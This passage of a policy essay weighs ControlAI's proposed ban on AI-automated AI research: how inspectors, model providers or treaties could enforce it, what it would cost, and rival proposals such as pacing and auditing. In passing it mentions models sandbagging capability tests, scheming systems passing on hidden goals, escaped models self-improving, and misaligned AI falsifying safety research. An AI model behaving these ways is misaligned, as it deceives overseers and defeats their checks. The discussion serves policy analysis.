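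METR's visit is the best evidence that outsiders can do this kind of work at all. But METR was studying the overall rate of progress, which is easier than establishing whether a person approved a particular experiment before it ran. METR was also there by agreement, and an inspector with legal powers would meet less cooperative companies. Anthropic's redactions would matter less to a regulator, which could presumably demand to see the evidence they kept from the public.

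Khanna proposes stationing independent auditors permanently inside every frontier laboratory, reporting directly to the agency. This looks more suitable than ControlAI's "challenge inspections", because the Home Secretary would usually need reasonable grounds for suspicion to inspect a laboratory specifically for automated research, and such grounds are hard to find from outside. Employees could supply them, and for a secret project they might be the only realistic source. The UK draft would set up anonymous reporting channels and protect staff who report in good faith.

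The Sanders bill avoids part of the problem, because a regulator can test what a model can do without knowing how anyone has used it. But a model can deliberately perform below its ability on such a test, which is known as sandbagging. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025) raised this among other problems. It was an entry in a June 2025 event where participants looked for flaws in *A Narrow Path*. The result also depends on the tools the model can use. The same weights may be mediocre at research in a chat window and much better when they can run code and launch experiments.

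### Policing at the model

A company that runs a model for others sees every request, so it could in principle enforce the ban on its customers. Anthropic tried a similar restriction in June 2026 to limit frontier AI research by users of its new model, Claude Fable 5. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic and later withdrew it.

The low figure suggests that a restriction of this kind need not bother most users, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the restriction would have worked. Few people do frontier AI research, so even a complete block would affect little traffic. Many of these researchers' requests, such as fixing a bug or speeding up a calculation, look like ordinary programming, and a researcher could also split a project into innocent-looking pieces.

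Anthropic did not apply the limit to itself. On 10 June, Willison (2026) published an objection on his blog that Anthropic, then the top laboratory, was still using its best model for frontier research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. The post proposes that the laboratory with the top model should instead stop using it for frontier work and give everyone else access, arguing that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

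That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier, and a third company could then do the same with the rival's model. The complaint about fairness is stronger. Enforcing the ban through the model relies on the company with the most to gain from an exception, so a regulator would still have to watch that company's own use. This approach also fails for open-weight models, which people can download, run on their own hardware and retrain to remove restrictions.

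### Human researchers and other countries

Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave people free to find better algorithms, as a reader of the *A Narrow Path* forum post pointed out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 would close this gap by restricting AI research by people as well as by machines. Inspectors would no longer have to prove that a model, rather than an engineer, came up with a forbidden method. But they would have to police ideas, which a person can work out on paper and test on a few chips that don't need a licence.

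Under ControlAI's UK draft, work done wholly abroad is not an offence, so a British ban would not prevent Anthropic or OpenAI from automating their research in California. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such an agreement.

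Apart Research's entry criticises Phase 0 for vague definitions and for giving states too little reason to join. ControlAI's UK draft partly answers both points. It defines automated research far more precisely than the sentence in the brief does, and it asks the government to seek a treaty with inspections and measures to induce outsiders to join, though it does not specify the inducements. Khanna's summary mentions targeted export controls, which would pressure China without offering it anything for complying.

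China would be the hardest case. A Chinese regulator would answer to a leadership that wants strong domestic AI companies, so those companies might well capture the regulator. City and provincial governments depend on local firms for jobs and tax revenue, and could shield them from inspectors sent by Beijing. Beijing could also sign a treaty and then quietly let a state laboratory break it. Other governments could check a compute limit partly from outside, by tracking chip sales and looking for large data centres. But to check the ban, they would need inspectors to read Chinese laboratories' internal logs, and China would surely demand the same access to American ones.

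## What would the ban cost, and what do its critics propose instead?

Even if a government could enforce the ban, it would have to decide whether the ban was worthwhile. People began debating this in the comments on the forum post that announced *A Narrow Path* in October 2024.

### The argument on the forum

One commenter argued for dropping the ban, keeping the plan's other three conditions and relying more on "reactive policy", presumably rules that take effect once a danger appears. The commenter thought the ban addresses few threats that the other conditions miss, or addresses them badly. They also thought it would be either too unpopular for a government to adopt or, in a milder form, too weak to be useful.

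The authors addressed only the cost in their reply, pointing out that the ban applies only to found systems. A reader answered that the rule was "still fairly onerous" if the definition covered nearly all useful AI.

The point about threats deserved an answer, because the other conditions already prohibit building superintelligence, running an AI that can escape, and deploying any AI without a safety case. It is hard to name a catastrophe that only the ban would prevent. The best candidate is a scheming system that passes its goals on to its successors. A sound safety case should rule out even that, but nobody knows how to write one for a system that hides its intentions.

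But the ban's main purpose is to gain time, so counting threats is a poor way to judge it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 18 of whom worried that automated AI research would amplify other dangers. "It just speeds up other threat models," one said. Even if the ban adds almost nothing to the list of threats the plan covers, it may give people longer to deal with each of them.

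The commenter's aside that the ban might work badly is harder to dismiss. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* describes a stolen or escaped model that keeps improving itself for months on other people's computers. Stealing a model is already illegal, so better security would help much more than another prohibition.

The prediction that the ban would be too unpopular looks less likely to be right than it did in 2024, now that members of Congress and more than 70 British MPs and peers support laws of this kind. None has passed, though, and the exception for human approval in ControlAI's own UK draft is the kind of concession the commenter expected. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level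 human supervision, up from 1% in March. Even with that exception, the draft might make a good part of this work illegal.

In the exchange about found systems, the reader was counting systems, while the authors were counting activities. The ban would apply to every chatbot but forbid only one kind of use, much as a law against phoning while driving applies to every phone but forbids very few calls. Anthropic expected its short-lived restriction on frontier AI research to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which suggests the authors were right that the ban would affect only a small share of use. That share is small because few people use AI to improve AI, and it has little to do with how the authors define found systems.

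The share is also larger than 0.03%, because the ban isn't limited to frontier research. A biologist who asks a chatbot for code to train a small network on cell images is using one found system to develop another, which breaks the rule on a plain reading of ControlAI's sentence. Data scientists do this every day. The share is very large inside the companies that most worry ControlAI. Google reports that its staff use AI to some degree in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration". In *AI 84 better than a podcast*, Mowshowitz (2024) had already called the condition "a tough ask even if you want it" and wondered what would happen to engineers who paste in code from a chatbot. The ban would therefore barely affect most users of AI, but it would force a frontier laboratory to reorganise nearly everything it does.

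### The costs and the supporters' answers

The ban's most obvious drawback is that it would slow AI progress. On the rough figures given earlier, full compliance would have slowed Anthropic by about 40% in October 2026, so a year's progress would have taken 20 months. The slowdown would grow as AI became better at research. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, if past returns to research effort held up and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They think this acceleration, which the ban would prevent, could bring medical cures and new technologies forward by years or decades.

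Supporters can answer that the ban is meant to slow progress. Those five weeks would also contain a year's worth of new dangers, and some defences cannot speed up to match. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The plan also promises an end to disease and extreme poverty, but later and under human control. The ban would leave today's models on sale, so a hospital could still use one to look for new drugs. But none of this helps people who are ill now and whom a better model would have cured.

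The loss of AI help with safety research is harder to justify. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. The ban would forbid much of it, because alignment researchers want to change how models behave. The ban would not affect another use he recommends, strengthening the world's cybersecurity so that a rogue AI can break into fewer computers.

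*Bare Minimum Mitigations* doesn't call for a ban, but it contains the best reply for supporters. A misaligned AI doing safety research could falsify experiments, plant bugs, or fail to report harmful behaviour in a model it was grading. People who trusted such results might be worse off than if they had none. But that is a reason to check the work, and people can check some of it, such as mathematical proofs, without trusting the AI that produced it.

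ControlAI's proposal would also give safety researchers 20 years to do the work themselves, but that time helps less if their research slows too. The compute caps in Phase 0 would hold back the largest models without affecting most safety research, whereas the ban would slow safety research along with everything else. An exemption for safety work would solve this in principle, but a regulator would struggle to police it, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product.

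Developers who ignored the ban would gain on those who obeyed it. Suppose two laboratories are four months apart, measured at the pace of progress before AI sped things up. The leader obeys the ban and moves at 1.2 times that pace, while its rival lets AI do the research and moves at twice that pace. The gap shrinks by 0.8 months every month, so the rival catches up in

4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 months.

ControlAI's answer is the international institutions of Phase 1. But it wants countries to adopt Phase 0 immediately, and countries don't negotiate such treaties in five months. A country that went first would be betting that others would follow. A professor in China interviewed by Field and colleagues gives some reason to take that bet. He described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and said that people in China thought an intelligence explosion was years away. This is one person's impression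 from 2025, and a great deal has happened since.

Governments might also abuse the powers they would need to enforce the ban. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except the one it favours. ControlAI proposes an independent regulator, which would reduce this risk, but its UK draft relies on a politician, the Home Secretary.

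### Rules that would let the work continue

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found the word "pace" too vague and in August proposed a definition. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as selling and applying its existing AI or doing research that would make further automation safer.

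Under pacing, OpenAI could have used GPT-4 as much as it liked to build GPT-5, provided the work stayed below the thresholds. Miotti considers using GPT-4 this way a clear case for prohibition. Above the thresholds, AI could still do alignment research. IFP expects that AI might improve much faster than it does today even with pacing.

But nobody has set the thresholds, and IFP lists which activities to pace as an open question. It would also be hard to tell when a company had crossed a threshold. When IFP was writing, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had begun a faster trend, while benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. A government that waited for such measurements to agree might act too late.

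Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger never came. They include a transparency law, at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI standards centre, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what runs in it. Supporters of the ban could accept nearly all of these preparations and would need some of them to enforce it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider a blunter rule, which would limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Its advantage over the ban is that it would apply whether a person or an AI came up with the improvement, so inspectors wouldn't have to find out who wrote the code. They would instead need a reliable measure of capability, which would be difficult to get if models deliberately underperformed on tests.

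*Bare Minimum Mitigations*, which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, would let AI do even more of the research. It concentrates on what developers should have in place before they reach either of two thresholds:

- AI agents automate most internal research, meaning that a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then its staff should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute.
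- AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. By then developers should be telling their governments quickly about new dangers, and should have security good enough to stop both thieves and the AI itself from taking the software out.

A laboratory that met these conditions could hand over almost all its research to AI, which the ban would forbid. However, no laboratory is required to follow the thresholds, and preparation may already be behind schedule. The paper estimated in April 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so they would not be ready until after April 2027. Anthropic may be close to the first threshold now. By the rough figure above, giving up AI would slow its research by about 40%, and losing half its researchers might slow it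 by about the same amount, because their work partly overlaps.

Other critics want people and AI to do the research together. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want developers to train AI specifically to collaborate with human researchers, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing what went wrong. The two Meta researchers expect this to be faster than aiming for full automation, because people and AI are still good at different things, and safer, because people could steer at every step. They would train models to give more of the considerable help that Miotti would forbid. They expect the result to be a superintelligence that can improve itself, which is what ControlAI wants to prevent.

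Weston and Foerster's proposal depends on people staying useful in AI research. The professor in China told Field and colleagues that once AI can run the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies will do everything they can to remove the humans. Weston and Foerster offer no rule to prevent this, whereas ControlAI's UK draft would legally require human approval.

### Is it too early for rules?

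Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, doubts that officials could yet design good standards for automated research. He argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, that an attempt would probably make safety practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to change both what standards are possible and which ones are desirable. His alternative resembles financial auditing. Laboratories would publish their safety plans, as California and New York already require, and private experts would verify that they followed them. (Ball discloses that he advises a verification institute and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.)

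The ban's drafting problems are some evidence for Ball's view. ControlAI's one-sentence rule would cover the biologist with her cell images, while its much longer UK draft might let a laboratory comply by clicking a button. But Ball's auditors would first check whether a laboratory keeps its own promises, so a company that had promised nothing about automated research could automate all of it and still pass that check.

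AI researchers are divided about fixed limits too. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues invited 182 of them to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

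Even supporters saw problems with red lines. A red line precise enough to measure, such as a benchmark score, no longer matches the danger very well. One researcher at a frontier company said getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare". Another interviewee thought a line drawn too early could handicap useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

Almost all the interviewees supported transparency, for example a duty to report how far a company has automated its research. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that they also agreed the government should get better at forecasting AI capabilities and building safeguards. This is limited evidence against the ban, because a regulator would need the same information to enforce one. Only five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. The sample also wasn't random, and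 ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviewers didn't ask about ControlAI's rule. The closest question, which was optional, was about a treaty against AI copying or improving itself autonomously, and someone could support that and still want engineers to keep their coding assistants.

The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. On 28 September, its policy director responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He urged countries to press companies to adopt the limits until researchers have made self-improvement safe. He also called for investment in hardware verification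 to make an agreement involving both China and the United States possible.

Brakel's demand is more urgent than IFP's pacing but much less definite than the ban. He sets no threshold or fixed term, and he does not say how strict the limit should be or whether AI may help with the research needed to lift it. If people have to do that research alone, the limit could last for decades. If AI may help, companies would be using automated research to make automated research safe, and somebody would have to check the results.
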